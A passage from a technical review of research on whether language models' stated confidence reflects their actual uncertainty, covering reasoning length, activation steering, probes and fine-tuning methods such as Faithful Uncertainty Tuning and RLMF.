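Pr(a) = Σ Pr(r) Pr(a | r), with the sum running over the chains.

If half of a model's reasoning chains lead to Bournemouth, it will name Bournemouth only about half the time, even if it gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99 at the end of each chain. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option, measured after the reasoning, especially when the choice was wrong. This is compatible with a wide spread of answers across chains. Miao and Ungar describe a related problem, "reasoning contamination", which occurs when a model solves a question and rates its confidence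 in the same reply.

The effect of length depends on whether the model or the researcher chooses it. A model that reasons for longer unprompted may be having difficulty. In one model in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), longer reasoning went with lower stated confidence (rank correlation −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty). When Yoon and colleagues instead forced further reasoning by adding "Wait," to reasoning that was already complete, calibration didn't reliably improve. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning at all, so much of their gain may come from the first few hundred tokens.

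Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with a larger reasoning budget. But its task was to guess whether climate scientists had labelled a statement as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. This is weak evidence about the gap between semantic and verbal uncertainty, because a model that overrates the experts' confidence may still accurately report how sure it is of its own guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 49% of the labels by reasoning and 89% with web search, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than reasoning. However, the labelled statements come from published reports, so a search might find the label itself.

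Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* had models review their own reasoning before rating their confidence. This improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What the methods cost

In Podolak and Verma's comparison, a direct answer with a confidence rating took about 15 tokens on average, while their longest forced reasoning took 3,400, more than 200 times as many.

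Kirchhof and colleagues report times and lengths, not token counts. Their ordinary models' greedy answers averaged 105 characters, or about 26 tokens at four characters per token. Ten answers and a summary would therefore take about 300 tokens, and 20 answers and a summary about 580. Going from ten samples to 20 seldom improved the score by more than a point, so ten seem to be enough for most purposes.

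Response time rises less steeply than the number of tokens, because a program can generate the samples in parallel. A greedy answer took 1.6 seconds, a summary after reasoning 2.5 seconds and a summary of ten samples 3.7 seconds. The model can't parallelize a single chain of reasoning, because it has to write the chain one token at a time. For short factual answers, sampling takes less compute than very long reasoning and describes the spread of answers better. Sampling loses the compute advantage if every sample needs its own long chain, as on a hard mathematics problem, where ten chains of 3,400 tokens would total 34,000 tokens.

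### Self-knowledge or reading?

A model can summarise ten replies by reading them, even if another model wrote them. When Kirchhof and colleagues checked their metric, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash write the good summaries from Qwen2.5's answers. The information about uncertainty comes from the sampling, and the summarising model only puts it into words. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 summaries of samples, hoping it would learn to write them without seeing samples. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones, which suggests that it memorised summaries instead of learning to describe its own answers.

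The reader model's results suggest that a rating after long reasoning may also depend heavily on reading the reasoning text. But models may have some estimate of their confidence before they explore alternatives. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to give only a confidence level, without reasoning, its ratings still had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12. Their interventions showed that it had formed a judgement before it was asked for a rating. That judgement concerns only the answer the model gave, however, so a model could have low confidence in "Bournemouth" without having identified Norwich as the answer it would otherwise have given.

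Researchers could test whether a model's stated confidence reflects self-knowledge or only the samples in its prompt by giving it another model's samples and describing them as its own. If its confidence followed those samples completely, the model would only be reading the prompt. If its confidence stayed closer to the spread of its own answers, it would be using some information that isn't in the prompt.

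## Can the gap be corrected inside the network?

Sampling shows how much a model's answers vary, but it takes several answers per question. Researchers can also use a probe to estimate uncertainty from the model's activations, then steer the model by adding a vector to those activations so that its wording matches the estimate. Ji and colleagues tried this with semantic and verbal uncertainty in 2025 and reduced confident errors in all four models they tested, partly by making the models refuse more questions. Later studies try to match stated confidence to accuracy.

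### Finding a direction for verbal uncertainty

If a network represents a property along a single direction, comparing averages can reveal it. Ji and colleagues had models answer questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA in one sentence, with a hedge if they were uncertain. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored how much doubt the answers conveyed. Ji and colleagues then chose the questions with the most doubtful and the most assertive answers and saved the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had begun to answer. In each layer, the direction is

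r = average activation for doubtful questions − average activation for assertive questions,

divided by its own length so that its length is 1. If a network used only two numbers per token, with averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0) and the direction (1, 0).

From the middle layers onwards, the two kinds of question formed clearly separate groups, and the directions from the three question sets were very similar. To test whether the direction affects the wording, Ji and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations of every token:

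new activation = old activation + αr.

The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B expressed more doubt when α was positive and less when it was negative. A direction found on TriviaQA had the same effect on the other two datasets.

Language models both selected the examples and scored the results, so they might have responded to some property of the text other than verbal uncertainty. Ji and colleagues therefore found the direction again with a different kind of model, which compared answers with a list of phrases such as "not a clue". Adding this version of the direction also increased Llama's verbal uncertainty on TriviaQA.

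The direction may have as much to do with refusing as with hedging. In the judge's instructions, an answer that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" gets a decisiveness of 0.6, or a verbal uncertainty of 0.4, and only a refusal gets 0 for decisiveness. The doubtful group in the correction experiments consisted of answers with a verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9, which an ordinary hedge wouldn't reach, so most of them were probably refusals.

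One of Ji and colleagues' examples fits this reading. Asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, the model correctly answered the Harlem River. With the direction's strength, α, at 0.14 or 0.70, it said it was uncertain but still named the river. At 1.4, it refused to answer, saying it was unable to verify the name.

### How closely the two uncertainties agree

Before steering, the correlation between semantic and verbal uncertainty depended heavily on the questions:

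| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The low values on PopQA partly come from consistent refusals, which have a semantic entropy of zero. Ji and colleagues found that 31% of PopQA questions got only refusals, compared with 1.4% on TriviaQA. The 70-billion-parameter Llama refused 14% of PopQA questions, compared with 43% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and its correlation was much higher.

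Ji and colleagues also tested whether the two uncertainties together detect errors better than semantic uncertainty alone. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the two values into a probability of error. These are some of the AUROC results:

| Model and questions | Semantic only | Verbal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
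| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

The combination beat semantic uncertainty alone in all nine pairings of model and question set, but often only slightly. The gain for Llama on TriviaQA was just 0.005. The median gain over the better single measure was about 0.015, and for Qwen on PopQA the combination was slightly worse than verbal uncertainty alone.

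The larger gains on PopQA may also come partly from refusals. Ji and colleagues counted refusals as "not a hallucination", so high verbal uncertainty helps the detector recognise them and classify them correctly. That is useful for sorting replies, but it doesn't show that a mismatch between verbal and semantic uncertainty reveals errors when a model does answer.

### Steering by the difference

The correction method first flags answers that are likely to be wrong and then steers the model as it answers those questions. The steering strength is the difference between the two uncertainties:

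α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, or 0 if the difference is negative.

Ji and colleagues divide the semantic entropy by its maximum, ln 10 for ten samples, so that semantic and verbal uncertainty are both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the running example, the entropy of 1.03 becomes 1.03/2.30 = 0.45. If the unhedged answer "Bournemouth" has a verbal uncertainty of 0.05, the strength is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. If the model had said "maybe Bournemouth", with a verbal uncertainty of 0.5, the difference would be negative and the method would not change the answer.

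The rule therefore only adds doubt. It can't remove a needless hedge, even though a negative α would do so.

Ji and colleagues also set an upper limit on α for each model: 0.4 for Mistral, 1 for the smaller Llama, 3 for Qwen and 4 for the larger Llama. Under the formula as written, limits of 3 and 4 would have no effect, because the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. They probably rescaled the difference for each model, since the same α has a weaker effect in a network with larger activations.

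Matching verbal uncertainty to scaled entropy doesn't quite make the wording faithful. If five of ten answers name Bournemouth and the other five name Norwich, the scaled entropy is ln 2/ln 10 = 0.30, so the rule stops adding doubt when verbal uncertainty reaches 0.30. But the model's intrinsic confidence in Bournemouth is 0.5, so a faithful answer should have a verbal uncertainty of 0.5.

The rule also misses cases like the mauveine question from the first section, where every resampled answer contradicted "Quinoline" but the entropy was zero. Comparing verbal uncertainty with intrinsic confidence in the claim would have caught this error.

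### How much of the gain is refusal?

An error counts as confident if the model doesn't refuse to answer and its wording conveys little doubt. Across the three question sets, the smaller Llama's confident errors fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all questions. Ji and colleagues report an average relative reduction of about 30% in the published abstract.

A confident error can disappear because the model hedges it, refuses to answer or corrects it. Since the share of correct answers also fell slightly, the errors that disappeared must, on balance, have become refusals. Subtracting the reported rates separates these refusals from the errors that remained but gained a hedge. The two middle columns and the last one give percentage points:

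| Model | Confident errors | Errors replaced by refusals | Errors that gained a hedge | Refusals | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 6.7 | 3.4 | 19.1% → 27.9% | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 11.5 | 6.3 | 7.8% → 21.2% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 5.0 | 8.5 | 16.2% → 22.1% | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 6.1% → 10.1% | 1.2 |

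Refusals account for about two-thirds of the reduction in Mistral and the smaller Llama. In Qwen and the larger Llama, more than half comes from hedges. Ji and colleagues present the method as a way to express doubt in words instead of abstaining, which fits the results for Qwen and the larger Llama better than those for the other two models.

About three-quarters of the smaller Llama's additional refusals after steering replaced wrong answers. Random refusals would have done so 40% of the time, because 40% of its answers were wrong before steering. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 60% to 64%.

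Steering loses some correct answers because the uncertainty estimate is noisy. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, Llama correctly named Auroras Encore in all the sampled answers that Ji and colleagues print. But the answers gave different jockeys and finishing times, which raised the entropy to 1.83. After steering, the model replied that it couldn't name the winner because it lacked access to real-time data. A model doesn't need real-time data to know the result of a 2013 race, so steering can add a misleading explanation along with the doubt.

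Ji and colleagues also steered with random vectors of the same strength. Some of the benefit remained:

| Questions | Confident errors before | Random vector | Verbal uncertainty vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| Natural Questions | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

Random vectors achieved about 43% of the reduction in errors on average across the three sets, and almost three-quarters of it on TriviaQA. This is possibly because the detector flags mostly wrong answers, so any disturbance that changes a flagged answer is more likely to remove an error than to spoil a correct answer. However, the random vectors hardly changed how much doubt the incorrect answers conveyed, while the chosen direction raised it from 0.49 to 0.61 on average. Part of the reduction in errors is therefore not specific to the chosen direction, although the effect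 on wording is.

Steering brought semantic and verbal uncertainty closer together. Their average correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.55 for the smaller Llama and from 0.28 to 0.60 for Mistral, but only from 0.32 to 0.39 for Qwen.

These results depend on sampling ten answers per question to measure semantic uncertainty. Ji and colleagues also tried replacing both measured uncertainties with estimates from probes on the question's last token, similar to the semantic entropy probes described earlier. With these estimates, the smaller Llama's confident errors fell only to 26.8% on average, a little over half the reduction achieved with measured values. The estimates also made the model express much more doubt about correct answers on PopQA, where their verbal uncertainty rose to 0.39, compared with 0.20 when the method used measured values.

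### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In March 2026, Miao and Ungar investigated whether a model's activations contain information about its accuracy that is missing from its stated confidence. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on questions from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (questions built around common misconceptions).

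To train the accuracy probe, the researchers prompted the model only for an answer and sampled 50 answers to each question. The probe learned to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. For the confidence probe, they prompted the model to give a 0–100 rating of its confidence that it could solve the problem, without solving it. In the base version of Qwen, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%.

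Each linear probe's weights on the activations define a direction. Miao and Ungar compared the two probes' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the probes' directions are about as unrelated as random ones.

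In a stronger test, Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predict stated confidence and removed them from the activations. A new accuracy probe still had 72% to 96% of the original explanatory power, depending on the layer. When they removed ten accuracy directions instead, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99%. Most of the information that predicts accuracy is therefore separate from the information that predicts stated confidence.

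They conclude that the model contains the necessary information but doesn't read it out. The probe's success doesn't fully establish this, because its training data include the correct answers, so it can learn that the model usually fails on, say, long geometry problems. The activations would then only need to represent the type of problem, and the estimate of the model's accuracy would come from the training labels. A probe that still works on questions very different from its training questions is better evidence that the model itself represents how likely it is to succeed.

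The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activation for low-confidence cases from that for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When the prompt asked Qwen only for a rating, the cosine similarity between the two differences reached +0.26 in layer 21. When it asked for a rating and a solution, the similarity fell to −0.63 in layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the network treats signs of effort as signs of confidence, which would raise its confidence on the problems that are hardest for it.

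The name implies more than the experiment shows. The combined prompt asks for the rating first and the solution afterwards, and Miao and Ungar read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either, so written reasoning could not have influenced the activations. The experiment shows that the relationship changes when the model is about to solve the problem, but the effort explanation is still a hypothesis.

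### Steering stated confidence towards estimated accuracy

To find a vector that changes stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked each question with 11 different prompts. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain of its mathematical abilities, another told it not to underestimate itself, and one added no remark. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences across all questions. Comparing answers to the same question controls for its topic and difficulty, but not for the prompt, because high and low ratings mostly came from different instructions. The vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

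The vector still controlled the ratings well. On MATH, Llama's average rating was 18% at a steering strength of −0.75, 45% without steering and 86% at +0.75. A vector found on MATH also worked on the other question sets for Llama and Mistral, but it moved Qwen's ratings on TriviaQA only between 53% and 64%. Vectors from base models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions.

The full method first uses the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model is to solve a problem, then corrects the estimate with a curve fitted to separate questions. It then picks the steering strength that, on average, produces a rating equal to the corrected estimate. For example, Llama's average rating on MATH was 45% without steering and 55% at a strength of 0.25, so a target of 50% would need a strength of about 0.12. Unlike Ji and colleagues' rule, this method can also raise the model's confidence.

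The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering. Miao and Ungar chose this design because steering confidence while the model was also solving the problem made its answers less accurate. The table gives the ECE on MATH. SteerConf, the comparison method, combines ratings from prompts that range from cautious to confident:

| Model | Ordinary rating | SteerConf | Two-stage steering |
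|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but these values give a factor between 3.4 and 10.6. Each steered rating is also an average over 50 samples, so a single rating would be less reliable.

The table lacks an important comparison with the probe's own estimate. The probe supplies the target, and steering only makes the model output it. A program could show the estimate to the user directly, with much less computation and perhaps a lower error. Steering is more useful when the uncertainty has to appear within the model's own text, but Miao and Ungar steered only a number on a separate line.

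### Why accuracy is not semantic uncertainty

Miao and Ungar's probe learned how often the model's answers are correct, not how often they agree. Suppose, for illustration, that the correct city is Norwich and the model's answer is Bournemouth:

| Ten resampled answers | Share that are correct | Intrinsic confidence in Bournemouth | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Bournemouth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
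| 5 Bournemouth, 5 Norwich | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 5 Bournemouth, 3 Norwich, 2 Swindon | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.03 |

In the first row, a probe that predicted accuracy perfectly would make the model state 0% confidence in an answer it gives every time. This would help the user and improve factual calibration, but it would make the stated confidence as unfaithful as possible. Steering by semantic uncertainty would leave the unhedged answer unchanged. The two methods would also aim for different wording in the last two rows, which have the same intrinsic confidence but different accuracy.

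Miao and Ungar's paper has "confidence-faithfulness gap" in its title, but its results concern factual calibration. Faithfulness and factual calibration coincide only when the share of sampled responses that give an answer matches that answer's chance of being correct. This match is less likely on problems that need several steps of reasoning, like those in MATH.

Unlike a semantic entropy probe, an accuracy probe needs an answer key for training, but it can learn to recognise kinds of question on which the model repeats the same mistake.

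### Changing the confidence report after the answer

Steering every token can change the answer along with the wording. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by intervening only after the model has finished its answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B solved mathematics problems and filled in a form with their reasoning, answer and a "yes" or "no" for whether they were confident. Qwen wrote "yes" for 97.5% of the problems, so its stated confidence was almost useless for flagging wrong answers.

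Between the answer and the "yes" or "no", the form contains six fixed tokens. A probe reads the activations there and estimates the probability that a confident answer is wrong. If this probability s is at least 0.5, the method changes the output of the attention heads in the next four layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The program multiplies each head's output by

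1 + (g − 1)s,

where g is a number learned for that head. With g = 0.2 and s = 0.8, the head keeps 36% of its output. With g = 1, nothing changes. If the probe's estimate is below 0.5, the program leaves all the heads alone. The training rewards a switch to "no" on wrong answers, penalises large losses of confidence on right ones, and keeps most values of g close to 1.

Li and colleagues trained the method on 5,000 problems and tested it on 5,000 others:

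| Model and place of intervention | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers switched to "no" | Right answers switched to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 0.219 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen, last fixed token | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, five earlier tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma, none | 0.263 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma, last fixed token | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma, five earlier tokens | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

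The percentages in the last two columns are of answers that originally had a "yes". The abstract reports the 82.2% for Qwen together with an ECE of 0.092 and damage to 5.1% of right answers, but these figures come from different settings. The setting that corrected 82.2% of the wrong answers also withdrew confidence from 10.8% of the right ones.

Right answers are more common than wrong ones, so switching even a small percentage of them to "no" can cause many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 confident answers are wrong. Intervening at the last token would switch about 16 of these to "no", along with about 9 of the 80 right answers, so roughly a third of the warnings would be false alarms. Intervening at the five earlier tokens would switch about 13 wrong answers and 4 right ones.

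Li and colleagues also tried ordinary steering, with a vector that runs from wrong answers marked "yes" to wrong answers marked "no". It switched the mark on only 0.1% of Qwen's wrong answers and 0.5% of Gemma's. This isn't strong evidence against steering in general, because Qwen so rarely wrote "no" that the "no" end of its vector came from at most about 125 of 5,000 answers. The tested strengths may also have been too low, since Ji and colleagues found that an earlier Qwen model needed stronger steering than Llama or Mistral.

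Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903, which means that the activations after the answer contain much more information about correctness than the "yes" or "no" does. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 27B stores a judgement just after its answer. But as with Miao and Ungar's method, a comparison with the probe's own estimate would show whether changing the heads adds anything beyond making the model write the result itself.

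### Reading the signal without steering

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues from the companies Goodfire and Eternis tested what a probe alone can do. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to answer questions about future events from news articles. The model reasons, gives a short answer and states the probability that the answer is right.

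The network's stated probability didn't reflect how much its answers varied. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2, the share of answers that agreed with the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, while the average stated probability stayed close to 50%. An estimate of the network's own uncertainty needn't change with the temperature, but users couldn't tell from the stated probability that the answers disagreed more.

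Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on activations from across the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be correct. On 3,020 answers to 302 new questions, the best-calibrated type of probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probability. When the model stated 93%, for instance, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe was no better than the stated probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758).

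An error of this kind may not require access to the network. A curve fitted to earlier forecasts could replace 93% with 70% and make similar corrections elsewhere, without changing the AUROC as long as it kept the order. The probe has a clearer advantage where it also ranks answers better, as it did for two larger general-purpose models that nobody had trained for this test:

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
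|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Some of the reasoning texts contained the answer or a stated probability, which could have helped the probes. Without these texts, the gain in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

A test on mathematics gives better evidence that such probes learn more than the type of question. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-8B on MATH and tested it on harder competition problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a measure based on token probabilities. They then repeated the test with a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe still ranked answers better than token probabilities did (0.929 against 0.865), but stated confidence had a slightly lower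 ECE after a fitted correction (0.125 against 0.143). Training can therefore remove some of the advantage of reading the activations.

The probe also detected influences that were missing from the written reasoning. Removing a single news article changed the stated probability by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

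### What the methods require

All of these methods need access to a model's activations, and the corrections also have to change them during generation. Developers can do this with their own models, and anyone can do it with a model whose weights are public, but customers who can use a commercial model only through its interface can't. Metacognitive prompts and summaries of sampled answers don't need this access.

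The settings are also specific to each model. Ji and colleagues chose the layers and maximum strength for each one. Li and colleagues had to choose layers and tokens, and their results were much weaker for Gemma than for Qwen. A developer would have to refit the probe and the vector for each new model and check that they still work on the questions users ask.

Most of the steered models are small by current standards. All came out between 2023 and 2025, and all except Llama-3.1-70B, which Ji and colleagues tested, have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest correlation before steering and the smallest relative reduction in confident errors, 21%. One large model isn't enough to show whether larger models generally have less to gain.

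The other main restriction is that these studies used short answers. Ji and colleagues used answers of at most one sentence, Miao and Ungar used a single rating, and Li and colleagues used a "yes" or "no". In a longer reply, only some claims need a hedge. If the model answers "Bournemouth, which is on the south coast", steering every token according to the uncertainty of the whole question may add doubt about the coast as well as the city.

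More selective steering may be possible. *U-Space* (2026) finds separate directions for several categories of uncertainty, including ambiguity, and scores every token on each. Adding the ambiguity direction to a chosen stretch of a model's reasoning lowered the model's confidence in that stretch. A similar method could let a model express doubt differently when a question is ambiguous and when the model lacks knowledge. The method would still need an estimate of the uncertainty in each claim to determine where and how strongly to steer.

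## Can models be trained to say how uncertain they are?

Steering has to change a model's activations every time it answers. Training changes the weights once, after which the model can express its uncertainty in an ordinary reply, even to customers who have no access to its activations. What the model learns depends mainly on the target, which is the level of confidence that training treats as right. A faithful target is based on how consistent the model's answers are, and a factual target is based on whether they are correct.

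In the running example, the faithful target for Bournemouth is 0.5, whichever city is correct. With a factual target, training marks each answer right or wrong, and over many questions the model learns how often answers like this one are right. If they are right 30% of the time, it should learn to state 30% confidence. If all ten answers repeated the same mistake, a faithful target would train the model to express certainty, while a factual target would train it to express doubt.

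### Adding hedges that match the model's own answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used a faithful target and needed no answer key. They call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Each model answered 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. A program compared every answer with the other nine and took the share that didn't contradict it as the confidence. It then looked up that confidence in a list of nine hedges, which draws on research into how people understand such phrases, and another language model worked the hedge into the answer. The running example would produce these training replies:

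| Answer | Copies among the ten | Agreement with the other nine | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bournemouth | 5 | 4/9 = 0.44 | "possible" |
| Norwich | 3 | 2/9 = 0.22 | "unlikely" |
| Swindon | 2 | 1/9 = 0.11 | "almost impossible" |

All ten replies go into the training set, so half of them still name Bournemouth. A model that reproduced this data perfectly would keep its original distribution of answers and only add the hedges. In practice the distribution shifted a little. A simpler variant, which appends a sentence such as "It is possible" to the unchanged answer, shifted it less than changing the prompt did.

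These are the cMFG scores on PopQA:

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Trained, hedge worked in | Trained, hedge appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

A model can score 0.75 by sounding half-certain every time, so Tulu's score of 0.71 proves little. The evidence for OLMo-2-13B is better because Eikema and colleagues also report how often it used each hedge. If those hedges were assigned to its answers at random, the score would be about 0.63, assuming that each hedge sits at the middle of its confidence band and that confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.78, so its hedges must carry information about its consistency. The effect also transferred to Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77).

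The hedges are less satisfactory. OLMo-2-13B described 34% of its PopQA answers as "impossible" and another 20% as "almost impossible". If a model's ten answers to a question name ten different cities, no answer has support from the other nine, so the method teaches the model to reply, for example, "It is impossible that the city is Bournemouth". The reply should convey ignorance, as a person would by saying "I have no idea", but a reader will take it as a confident denial, which may be false.

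The accuracy figures don't reflect this problem, because the program counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. "It is impossible that the city is Bournemouth" would count as correct if the city was Bournemouth. By this measure, the accuracy of OLMo-2-13B with worked-in hedges fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions.

Placing the hedge first can also change which answer the model gives. In the printed examples, hedges worked into the sentence come before the name. Suppose four of ten answers name Bournemouth and the other six each name a different city. The four Bournemouth training replies would then begin with "It is somewhat doubtful" and the other six with "It is impossible". Greedy decoding would choose the more common opening and then one of the six rare cities, even though Bournemouth was the model's most likely answer.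 This can't explain all of the lost accuracy, since models trained to add the hedge after the answer lost about as much.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own faithfulness

In June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* used a reward instead of imitation to train models. Its method, RLMF, first trains a model to give each sentence a number that faithfully expresses how uncertain it is. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then turns the numbers into hedges, so a developer can change their style without retraining the first model.

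During training, the model writes several replies to each question. For every reply, the program measures the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence from sampled answers and calculates F, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close enough to it. The model also predicts this share, without seeing the result. If its prediction is P, the quality of its self-judgement is

Z = 1 − (P − F)².

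The model is therefore judging whether its stated confidence is faithful, which is a different question from whether its answer is right.

Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind compares each reply's reward with the group average and makes above-average replies more likely. RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of that difference by 1 + Z, but only when the reply is more faithful than average. Suppose the model writes "Bournemouth, 50%" and its intrinsic confidence is 0.5, so F is 1, and the reply's faithfulness reward is 0.20 above average. If the model predicted 0.9 for F, then Z = 0.99 and the difference grows to 0.40. If it predicted 0.2, then Z = 0.36 and the difference grows to 0.27.

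RLMF's total reward also includes correctness, factual calibration and format. It therefore needs an answer key, unlike Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, and doesn't optimize for faithfulness alone.

After some practice with the output format, the models trained on 2,000 PopQA questions. These are averages over ten question sets, including mathematics and science, with faithfulness measured by cMFG\*:

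| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cMFG\* | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B, cMFG\* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Same rewards without self-judgement | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

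With a MetaFaith prompt and no training, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. On PopQA, the model trained with RLMF was about equally faithful at every level of intrinsic confidence, which would be impossible if it hedged every answer the same way.

The paper reports that RLMF improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure is for Qwen, which scored 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.83 with RLMF. Llama gained 9%. Most of Qwen's gain came on datasets it was not trained on. On PopQA, its training set, Qwen scored 0.75 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.85 with RLMF, compared with 0.20 and 0.82 on HaluEval. RLMF also transferred well from other training sets, averaging 0.80 or 0.81 after training on unanswerable questions, hallucination detection or mathematical word problems.

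It is harder to say how much of this comes from self-judgement. The factor 1 + Z is never below 1, so it also increases the overall reward for faithful replies, and the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't separate the two effects. The gains in accuracy can be explained by the reward for correct answers, which improved models without self-judgement about as much.

The training also seems sensitive to which questions it uses. The model rated how well its wording matched its confidence on each question, and the program kept the 2,000 questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When the researchers chose questions at random instead, Qwen's accuracy fell to 23%, less than half its accuracy before training.

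Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did worse here than in its original paper, particularly on Qwen's accuracy. Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual questions. Training on one-sentence answers may harm a model's ability to work through mathematical problems, though the averages alone can't confirm this.

Human raters preferred RLMF's hedges to those of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. This preference mostly reflects Gemini's rewriting, since the trained model supplies only the numbers.

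### A failed plan and its rescue

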